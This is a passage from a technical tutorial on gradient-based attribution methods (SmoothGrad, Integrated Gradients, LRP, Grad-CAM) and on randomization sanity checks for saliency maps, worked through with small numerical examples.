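The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. At (1.1, 1) with σ = 1, the gradient for x1 has a standard deviation of about 1.12 across copies. An average over 50 copies is therefore typically off by 0.16, and halving that error takes 200 copies. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their heatmaps beyond 50 copies, but differences too small to see in a heatmap can still matter when comparing scores.

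Each copy needs its own backward pass, so researchers have looked for methods that take less computation. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses a formula instead of sampling to make the network's on-off switches gradual. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) blurs the finished heatmap. The blurred heatmaps located objects better than SmoothGrad in all but one of the paper's comparisons, but blurring mixes the scores of neighbouring pixels and does not give the gradient of a blurred model.

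The original evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues found its heatmaps consistently more coherent than those of plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest heatmaps but often failed, especially on uniform backgrounds. Training the network on noisy images made the heatmaps even clearer. These comparisons don't show whether the specks that smoothing removed were meaningless. Smilkov and colleagues accept that scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide part of the correct explanation.

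### VarGrad

VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but reports the variance of the gradients instead of their average. At (3, 1) with σ = 1, it gives both inputs of the example network a score of 0.36. At (1.1, 1), where the neurons are close to switching, both scores rise to 1.25. A high score therefore means that the gradient is unstable, which does not necessarily mean that the feature is important. In the investment model, both scores are zero because the gradient is the same everywhere, even though both investments contribute to the capital.

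Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) use a Taylor series to reach a similar conclusion in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*. Their series for VarGrad contains only higher-order derivatives of the output, so they call the method independent of the gradient.

They also conclude that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth", which does not follow from their result. Their series for SmoothGrad is the gradient plus terms in its even-order derivatives. Expanding a Gaussian blur of the gradient gives the same terms, so the series describes smoothing. The series also requires a smooth function, and a ReLU network is not one. Its higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the series reduces to the plain gradient. At (0.9, 1) this gives (0, 0), while the true average is (0.47, −1.42).

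### Integrated Gradients

SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, and its scores do not add up to the output. Integrated Gradients is a decomposition. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature i as

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · average of ∂f/∂x_i along the straight line from x′ to x

where x′ is the baseline. The average is an integral over the points x′ + α·(x − x′), as α goes from 0 to 1.

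In the example network, the line from the baseline (0, 0) to (3, 1) consists of the points (3α, α). The total of h1 is 2α, so h1 is active along the whole line. The total of h2 is 4α − 2, so h2 becomes active halfway. The gradient is (2, −2) on the first half and (1, −3) on the second, which averages to (1.5, −2.5). Multiplying this average by (3, 1) gives scores of 4.5 and −2.5.

These sum to 2, the difference between the two outputs. To prove completeness in general, let g(α) be the output at the point x′ + α·(x − x′). By the chain rule, its slope is

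g′(α) = sum over i of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the scores sum to g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). A ReLU network has no gradient where a neuron switches, but its output is continuous there, so a finite number of such points on the line does not affect the result.

DeepLIFT gave the same scores for this network. With one hidden layer, each neuron's total changes at a constant rate along the line, so the average slope of the ReLU equals DeepLIFT's difference quotient. In deeper networks, the two methods can give different scores.

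Averaging the gradient along the line from zero to the input also corrects for saturation. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so the score for x is 0.5·2 = 1, the whole output. In the two-input network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 1), each input makes the other redundant, and both have a score of 0.5.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. With m = 1, the only point is the input, and a zero baseline gives gradient times input, (3, −3) in the example. With m = 5, the scores are (4.2, −2.6). They sum to 1.6 instead of 2, so five steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the correct total, but they used up to 1,000 for a translation network.

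The researchers also used the scores to find faults in networks, which they could then check by other means. A network that sorted questions by the kind of answer they need had learned to treat the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a network for predicting the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical scores although their neighbours differed. This led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

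### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could separate a bad attribution method from a bad model, so they argued from properties that any attribution should have. Besides completeness, these are:

- If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The paper calls this Sensitivity(a), and completeness implies it.
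- A feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero (Sensitivity(b)).
- Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they compute it (implementation invariance).
- If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity).
- If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal scores (symmetry).

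Two small functions show why implementation invariance matters:

f = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1)

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2)

The functions f and g agree whenever x2 is zero or positive. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because it uses only gradients of the function as a whole. This calculation contradicts Sarpong and Commey, who list the Rescale rule as implementation invariant. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists both DeepLIFT and LRP as failing implementation invariance, but whether LRP fails depends on the rule. The basic rule passes in a ReLU network because it equals gradient times input, which gives (3, −1) for both functions. If it leaves the bias out of the denominator, it gives the same values as DeepLIFT and fails.

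The axioms narrow the choice to path methods, which integrate the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. Among single paths, only the straight line always preserves symmetry. But averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. The example network's Shapley values, (3.5, −1.5), are the average of the attributions from two paths along the edges of a rectangle, one for each removal order. They satisfy every axiom in the list but differ from (4.5, −2.5).

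For the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to x1, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective". At (1, 1), the straight line from the baseline runs along the kink where the inputs are equal, so the Integrated Gradients scores depend on how the function is written, as they do for gradient times input. The guarantees of symmetry and implementation invariance do not cover this case.

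### What the baseline costs

Gradients need no baseline, so Integrated Gradients solves saturation by adding a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, because the scores then divide up the output itself. This condition leaves a great deal open, as the example network shows at (3, 1):

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
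|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4.5 | −2.5 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (2.8, 1.6) | 0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | −2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Three of these baselines have an output of zero, but one gives x2 a negative score, one a score of zero and one a positive score. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal. They warn against using an image whose output is zero only because someone has altered it to deceive the network, since the alteration would appear in the heatmap.

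The row for (1, 1) illustrates that a feature equal to its baseline value always scores zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. With a black baseline, a black pixel can never count as important, even if the object is black. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrates this on ImageNet photographs. A grey or white baseline only moves the problem to another colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the choice of baseline as a question about what it means for a feature to be missing.

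The points between the baseline and the input matter too, since they may be unlike anything in the network's training data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that the average state of a physical system may never occur, and that a line between two possible states may pass through impossible ones. It also describes having to specify a baseline as an advantage, because this makes explicit which question the explanation answers.

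### Many baselines and other paths

Expected Gradients replaces the single baseline with examples from the training data and averages the results. A pixel is then guaranteed a score of zero only if it matches every example. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that the scores sum to the network's output minus its average output on the baselines. If (0, 0) and (2, 2) are equally likely baselines for the example network, the scores are (2.75, 0.25) and sum to 3. The score for x2 is small because it averages two large effects with opposite signs, −2.5 and 3.

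*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws its baselines from the straight-line path, which is equivalent to giving more weight to gradients near the input. If the baselines are spread evenly over the line from (0, 0), the example network's scores become (1.88, −1.38). They sum to 0.5 because the average output along the line is 1.5.

Other methods replace the straight line with a different path. Every path between the same endpoints gives the same total attribution, but divides it differently among the features. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several of these methods. Guided Integrated Gradients changes features with small gradients first, Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image and sharpens it, and other variants use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026)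 follows a causal graph, so that changing one feature also changes the features it influences. These paths can avoid unrealistic inputs, but each adds a modelling choice. Guided Integrated Gradients also loses the symmetry property that singled out the straight line.

### FullGrad and Grad-CAM

FullGrad avoids a baseline by scoring the biases as well, which accounts for the 2 that gradient times input misses in the example network.

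Srinivas and Fleuret prove that scores for the inputs alone cannot always both account fully for the output and, like the gradient, stay the same throughout a region where the same neurons are active. Within such a region, a ReLU network with n inputs is a linear function with n weights and a bias, and n scores cannot in general encode n + 1 numbers. Integrated Gradients scores account fully for the output but can change within a region. Doubling the example input to (6, 2) leaves the gradient at (1, −3) and the output at 2, but changes the scores from (4.5, −2.5) to (7.5, −5.5).

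Unlike the terms of the exact decomposition, the pixel scores in the FullGrad heatmap do not sum to the output, because Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values, rescale the terms and enlarge the bias maps of the convolutional layers to the size of the image. The version people use also leaves out the biases of the fully connected layers, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes.

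Grad-CAM averages gradients over the positions in each feature map of a late layer and uses the average as the map's weight. Positive and negative gradients can cancel in this average, leaving a blank heatmap. Suppose a layer has one feature map with two positions, the class score is the first value minus the second, and the values are 2 and 0. The score of 2 comes from the first position, but the gradients are 1 and −1, so their average is zero and the heatmap is blank. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each value by its own gradient without averaging and gives 2 and 0. Sarpong and Commey describe its heatmaps as more faithful but less smooth.

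### Manipulated explanations

The jumps in the gradient also make explanations open to manipulation. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered photographs so that the network's output stayed almost the same but its heatmap matched one they chose. This attack does not change the network, unlike the shift that put a cat into the heatmap of a digit.

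They searched for an altered image x_adv that minimizes

|h(x_adv) − target heatmap|² + γ · |f(x_adv) − f(x)|²

where h is the explanation method and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. The search itself needs the gradient of h, which for a ReLU network involves second derivatives that are zero. They therefore replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation during the search and tested the finished image on the original network.

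They ran this attack on 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP with the z-plus and z-B rules, and PatternAttribution. In every case the heatmap closely resembled the target, the change to the photograph was hardly visible, and the predicted class stayed the same. The attack also worked on three other architectures.

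Dombrowski and colleagues explain this through curvature. Inputs that give the same output form a contour, like a line of equal height on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the contour bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient without changing the output. In the example network, the points (1.49, 0.49) and (1.53, 0.51) both have an output of 2. The contour bends between them where h2 switches on, and the gradient changes from (2, −2) to (1, −3).

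Their remedy is to round off the bends. They compute the explanation on a copy of the network in which softplus replaces each ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(β·z))

A large β gives almost a ReLU and a small β gives a gentler curve. They prove that, under certain conditions, the direction of the gradient changes by at most

β · C · (distance along the contour)

where the constant C depends on the weights. With β = 1, the gradients at the two points above become (0.97, −1.96) and (0.96, −1.98).

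Softplus smoothing is closely related to SmoothGrad. For a single ReLU neuron, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the softplus gradient equals the ReLU gradient averaged over a particular kind of noise that resembles a normal distribution. In deeper networks, the two methods' explanations only look similar. Softplus smoothing needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

In their experiments, lowering β restored the original heatmaps for all six methods, and SmoothGrad did about as well. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly, but this is considerably harder. Smoothing makes explanations more stable, but not necessarily correct. It may also do little against someone who controls the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that such a person can freely change a model's gradients in directions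 that lead away from realistic data without changing its outputs on that data.

### Integrated Gradients inside language models

Text adds a difficulty because there is nothing halfway between two words. A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Captum library applies Integrated Gradients to these numbers and combines the results into one score per token. The embeddings along the path generally don't correspond to any word, and neither does the usual baseline of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues defend that baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

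*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies Integrated Gradients to both parts of each layer in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The attention part moves information between tokens through several parallel heads, and the feed-forward part processes each token separately. Integrated Gradients explains a single number, but each part outputs a vector, so *LIG* explains the length of the vector's change from its value at the baseline. This ignores the direction of the change, which may matter to later layers.

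The contributions to each part sum to this length by completeness, so dividing them by the length gives shares that sum to 1. To trace one token's influence on another through a layer, the method multiplies the first token's share in each head by that head's share in the output and adds up the results. The resulting shares still sum to 1, so completeness preserves the total as conservation does in LRP.

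Using the language model BERT, they tested whether these combined shares match those from applying Integrated Gradients to the whole layer at once. The choice of attention baseline affected the match most. The match was closest when the baseline replaced every token with the one whose output they were explaining. But that token then equals its own baseline and scores zero, like a black pixel with a black baseline, so they had to estimate its share separately. A close match shows only that two uses of the same method agree, and both could misrepresent the layer in the same way.

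### One prediction under every method

The table lists the scores for the example network at (3, 1), where the output is 2. It gives sums only for methods that assign parts of the output or measure the effect of removal. It omits Grad-CAM because the network has no feature maps with positions.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 2 | −3 | −1 | How much does the output fall if only this input becomes zero? |
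| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2 | What does the input add on average, over all orders of adding the inputs? |
| Gradient | 1 | −3 | | How fast does the output change with the input? |
| Saliency map | 1 | 3 | | How fast does it change, in either direction? |
| Explanation vector | 0.105 | −0.315 | | How fast does the class probability change? |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.92 | −2.76 | | How fast does the average output of noisy copies change? |
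| Softplus smoothing, β = 1 | 0.88 | −2.64 | | How fast does the output of a softened network change? |
| VarGrad, σ = 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | | How much does the gradient vary nearby? |
| Deconvnet, guided backpropagation | 2 | −2 | | What is left of the gradient without negative signals? |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP rule | 3 | −3 | 0 | How much would removal lower the output if the gradient stayed constant? |
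| FullGrad, with 2 for the bias | 3 | −3 | 2 | How do inputs and biases together make up the output? |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0.5 | 1.92 | −1.92 | 0 | As for the basic rule, with weak neurons damped |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | How does the output divide if only positive contributions to each neuron count? |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 5 | −5 | 0 | How does it divide if positive contributions count double? |
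| DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 4.5 | −2.5 | 2 | How do the inputs share the change in output from (0, 0)? |
| Taylor-type decomposition, Integrated Gradients, baseline (2.8, 1.6) | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 | How do they share the change from the nearest input with an output of zero? |

The last two rows give x2 opposite signs because its value of 1 is above one baseline and below the other. Two heatmaps of the same photograph can disagree for the same reason. Sarpong and Commey therefore advise against treating a disagreement between methods as information about the model unless the methods use the same baseline, path and way of altering the input.

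## Do the explanations depend on what the model has learned?

A heatmap should explain what a particular trained network does, so it should change if random numbers replace the weights the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this and found that some popular methods gave nearly the same heatmap either way. Later work explained why this happens for guided backpropagation and several LRP rules. LRP's developers replied that the tests are a poor way to rank methods.

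### Randomizing weights and labels

The weight test compares two heatmaps of the same image, one from the trained network and one from a copy with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues started at the output layer and randomized one block of layers after another until no learned weights were left. They also randomized a single layer and kept the rest. They tested Inception v3, divided into 17 blocks, and several smaller networks for MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

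The label test randomizes the training labels instead. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, because shuffling destroys the connection between image and label. If a heatmap of a CT scan looked the same whether the network had learned from real diagnoses or shuffled ones, it couldn't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

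Their measures of similarity included rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Rank correlation shows whether two heatmaps put the pixels in the same order. SSIM compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heatmaps from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from the two failing methods hardly changed as the weights became random. When the model was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit.

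Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Their heatmaps still showed a bird's outline after several blocks had been randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as randomization began when the signs were included.

The example network shows how this can happen. Suppose randomization changes the output weights from 2 and −1 to −1 and 2. At (3, 1), the gradient changes from (1, −3) to (1, 3), and gradient times input changes from (3, −3) to (3, 3). x2 now raises the output instead of lowering it, but a heatmap of absolute values looks the same.

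The outline remains visible because gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the image itself. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the structure of the image still dominated the result. The effect was strongest for images with many zeros, such as digits on an empty background.

### Edges and a software bug

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter involves no trained model, yet its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

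"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" explains why gradient explanations can resemble the output of an edge detector, using a network that has a single 3 × 3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. Each pixel affects nine neurons, and its gradient depends only on which of the nine are active. In a uniform part of the image, the pattern of active neurons is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. Even an untrained filter can therefore trace the outline of an object, and a viewer who expects the object to matter may take that outline as confirmation that it does.

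The result for guided backpropagation was partly due to a bug in the original code. Sixt and colleagues found that the bug kept the heatmaps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when early layers were randomized. With the bug fixed, randomizing those layers changes the heatmaps. This agrees with an experiment by Nie and colleagues on VGG-16, in which randomizing the dense layers near the output made almost no difference to guided backpropagation, but randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred its heatmap. The method therefore depends on learned weights, but very little on the ones that turn visual features into a choice of class.

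### How the z-plus rule loses the class

In 2020, Sixt and colleagues ran the weight test on a wider range of modified backpropagation methods. They found that the alpha-beta rule of LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and PatternAttribution were largely insensitive to the later layers, as were guided backpropagation and the deconvnet.

For the z-plus rule, which divides relevance only among positive contributions, they could prove why. The shares in one layer form a matrix with no negative entries. Each column lists the fractions of one upper neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below. Passing relevance through several layers means multiplying their matrices.

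In a small example, every layer has two neurons, and the same matrix A = [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]] distributes relevance from each layer to the one below. According to the first column, the first neuron in a layer passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second. The two neurons at the top are the logits for "cat" and "dog", each starting with a relevance of 1.

| Layers passed | Explanation of "cat" | Explanation of "dog" | Difference |
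|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

The two classes have clearly different explanations after one layer, but their heatmaps would look the same after five because the product of the matrices approaches rank one. The columns of a rank-one matrix are all multiples of a single column, so relevance that passes through it comes out in the same proportions whichever class it started from.

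This happens because each additional layer replaces the columns with mixtures of those columns. With non-negative weights, mixing can bring the columns closer but can't move them further apart. Negative shares remove this limit. For example, a matrix with the columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) also conserves relevance, but its two explanations differ by 2 after one layer and by 32 after five.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. If every neuron passed all its relevance to a different neuron below, the columns would never mix. Something similar happens in convolutional layers, where a neuron passes relevance only to a small area of the layer below, so explanations converge quickly within each area but more slowly across the whole image.

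To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues used 200 ImageNet images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deep residual network. For each image, they replaced the relevance in an upper layer with five random vectors in turn and passed each one down through the network. They calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified rule they tested except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, although convergence was weaker on VGG-16 for the alpha-beta rule with α = 5 and β = 4. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged, even though it allows negative messages. For the z-plus rule, the median similarity was within a millionth of 1 even in a six-layer network.

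They also compared each image's heatmap for the correct class with its heatmap for a randomly chosen class, without changing the network. The SSIM between the two heatmaps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one photograph, the z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. This is the most direct evidence against using the z-plus rule throughout a network, because it involves no random weights.

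DeepLIFT avoids convergence because positive and negative relevance influence each other whenever they pass through negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. The basic LRP rule avoids convergence because it is a form of gradient times input, and the gradient's matrices contain negative numbers.

Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why few people had noticed the problem. Most ImageNet photographs show a single object, so a heatmap that marks the object looks right for any class. When a heatmap does look strange, people can easily blame the network. Sixt and colleagues also accept that some uses may not be affected much, such as brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, where local signs of damage are informative and there is little evidence for a competing class.

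### Contrastive LRP and composites

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had already noticed in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* that LRP heatmaps hardly depend on the class being explained. They applied the z-plus rule, with the z-B rule at the input, to three ImageNet networks. For each image, they made one heatmap for each of the three most probable classes and one for a random group of ten other classes. The four heatmaps were nearly identical.

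They attributed this to the active neurons and the positions that max-pooling selects, which are the same for every class. These restrict where relevance can go, but they can't be the whole cause, because the gradient passes through the same neurons and positions and still changes greatly with the class. Sixt and colleagues also reject this explanation.

The remedy that Gu and colleagues propose, contrastive LRP, makes one heatmap for the class and another for its opposite. It subtracts them and keeps the positive part:

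R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_opposite)

In one version, the opposite consists of all the other classes, which share the original class's score equally. In another, it is the same class with the signs of its output weights reversed. Gu and colleagues report that contrastive LRP did better than ordinary LRP at locating the right object and in a test that removes parts of the image.

The subtraction removes what the heatmaps have in common, including any feature that supports both classes equally, but it doesn't stop the convergence. In the matrix example, subtracting the "dog" explanation from the "cat" explanation after five layers leaves (0.0024, 0). If software then stretches the colours to cover the full range, the first feature appears to be the only reason for "cat", although the heatmap shows only 0.24 per cent of the relevance.

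Contrastive LRP can also subtract too much relevance for the other classes. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives an example in which the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance that a neuron should have received, so the method assigns relevance to the wrong input.

Composites use the basic rule near the output, so explanations for different classes do not converge there. When Sixt and colleagues randomized VGG-16, heatmaps from a composite changed, but the explanations still began to converge in the convolutional layers, where the composite switches to the alpha-beta rule. The dense layers could make a region brighter or darker but had little effect on the details within it. This is enough to separate a cat from a dog on the other side of the picture, which may be why composites did so well on the VOC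 photographs with several kinds of object. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the composite did not solve the problem.

### Heatmaps that resemble the input

The rank-one theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because that method removes negative signals at every ReLU and so does not multiply the signal by a fixed matrix. Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation roughly copies the image in an untrained network, and found that small filters were essential for this. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons reproduced an image less well than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

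Training changes which parts of the image appear in the explanation. Early filters in VGG-16 respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges disappear, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues found that the weights entering different neurons in the first dense layer have very similar distributions, so a guided backward pass from any of these neurons gives almost the same picture. Choosing another class only changes how the method mixes these pictures, so the result barely changes.

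They confirmed this by imperceptibly altering a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed considerably, but the heatmaps from guided backpropagation and the deconvnet did not.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends this theory to the z-plus rule and deep Taylor decomposition. These methods and guided backpropagation all leave out some negative terms from the gradient calculation. Zheng and colleagues prove that this brings the backward signal closer to the direction of the layer's input, an effect they call alignment.

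Suppose a layer has two active neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its input is (3, 1), so the activations are 3 and 1. If the backward signals are 1 and −1, the gradient is (1, −1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the input. If both signals are 1, the result is (1, 1), with a similarity of 0.89. If the signals are proportional to the activations, the result is proportional to the input.

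Alignment therefore builds up from layer to layer. A signal that resembles one layer's activations produces one that resembles the activations of the layer below, and eventually one that resembles the image. Random weights do not interrupt this, because the weights of active neurons still point roughly towards their input. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the gradient's rule with a modified one in more and more layers of VGG-16, starting from the top, the similarity to the image rose. It was higher with random weights than with trained ones.

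They also claim that their theory predicts the methods' behaviour better than the rank-one theorem. They set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25 per cent of the inputs to a dense layer. The heatmaps lost much of their content, although the rank-one theorem, they say, predicts no change. But the theorem excludes matrices with zero or orthogonal columns, and removing nearly all the weights is likely to produce such columns. The experiment therefore shows that the theorem doesn't apply to every change in the upper layers, but it doesn't show that the theorem fails for ordinary networks.

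Zheng and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps show which information from the image the network uses, not how important each pixel is. For a photograph of a bird, the trained network's heatmaps kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches. Showing what information the network uses may be useful, but it doesn't explain why the network preferred one class to another.

### Objections from LRP's developers

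In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defend the methods that do badly on these checks. Several of these researchers helped develop LRP. They accept that explanations should depend on the model's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much the heatmaps change when the weights are randomized.

Binder and colleagues first show that two kinds of test rank the methods differently. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they blurred the regions that each method scored highest and tracked the class probability. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, whereas the weight test had ranked guided backpropagation below all three. They admit that blurring creates unnatural images, so their test isn't a perfect standard either.

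One cause of the conflict is that SSIM rewards noise. For two heatmaps A and B, it contains the factor

(2 · covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. If A and B are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that returned new random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect score without explaining anything. Gradients in deep networks also resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage in the ranking.

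Another cause is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If these layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can make the lake relevant, so a faithful heatmap should be blank there both before and after randomization.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential when the weights are randomized. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives equal numbers of large and small activations, and the large ones are ten times the size of the small ones. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that the small activations together contribute at least as much as the large ones, given that the large ones' total contribution is positive. In this case, the probability is only about 3 per cent. The output may change completely, but it still depends mostly on the same regions.

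Residual networks preserve even more, because their skip connections carry signals past the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated with the old ones. The LRP heatmap hardly changed, either as a whole or in the part that came through the skip connection.

These arguments show that some similarity after randomization is legitimate, but they do not address the class comparison by Sixt and colleagues, in which the network keeps all its learned weights and only the class changes. Also, the VGG-16 heatmaps that Binder and colleagues show come from a composite with the gamma and basic rules, not from the z-plus rule applied in every layer.

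Zheng and colleagues also question the role of strong activations. They made heatmaps from the largest 10 per cent of a layer's activations and from the smallest non-zero 10 per cent. The two heatmaps differed when they started from a lower layer but were almost the same when they started from a higher one, which large activations alone can't explain.

### Revised tests and what a result means

Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomization affects a heatmap at all. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test so that it could still measure quality. The two groups share two members.

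Their Smooth MPRT reduces noise by averaging each method's heatmaps over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing them, much as SmoothGrad does. It also randomizes the network from the input upwards. With these changes, gradient methods looked considerably less sensitive to the weights, while guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule still scored about the same. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

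Their Efficient MPRT doesn't compare heatmaps pixel by pixel. It sorts a heatmap's scores into bins and calculates their entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The result is the relative increase after randomizing the whole network:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A random network should give a less orderly heatmap, so an increase in entropy counts in the method's favour. But entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are, so if randomization just moved every score to a different pixel, the heatmap could look completely different and the change in entropy would still be zero.

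The revised test changed the rankings considerably and put guided backpropagation ahead of the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method did best on every task. In some settings, random scores ranked slightly above SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or the epsilon rule. Hedström and colleagues also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably each test responds to small and large disturbances. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the revised ones scored between 0.53 and 0.74.

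The explanations from all ten methods changed to some degree when the weights became random, so all ten methods passed in the minimal sense that Binder and colleagues recommend. Passing is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, because reversing the sign of every gradient score would produce wrong explanations that pass just as easily. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

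A failed randomization test can be more informative if we know which layers were randomized. A heatmap that stays the same when the class-specific layers are randomized can't explain the choice of class, though it may still show what the earlier layers detected. Comparing heatmaps for two classes can reveal a similar problem without creating an unrealistic network. This comparison needs one more backward pass and works best on an image that contains evidence for both classes.

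Researchers still use several versions of the weight test. *Unifying VXAI* lists randomization of the whole network, of single layers, and of successive layers from either end. *Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still reports SSIM after randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16, but only as a complementary check on its new form of LRP.

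The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a medical image network that produces its own heatmaps. After the network was completely randomized, its heatmaps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which suggests that learning hardly mattered. But the most important tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth heatmaps without negative scores can have a high cosine similarity even if their peaks are in different places.

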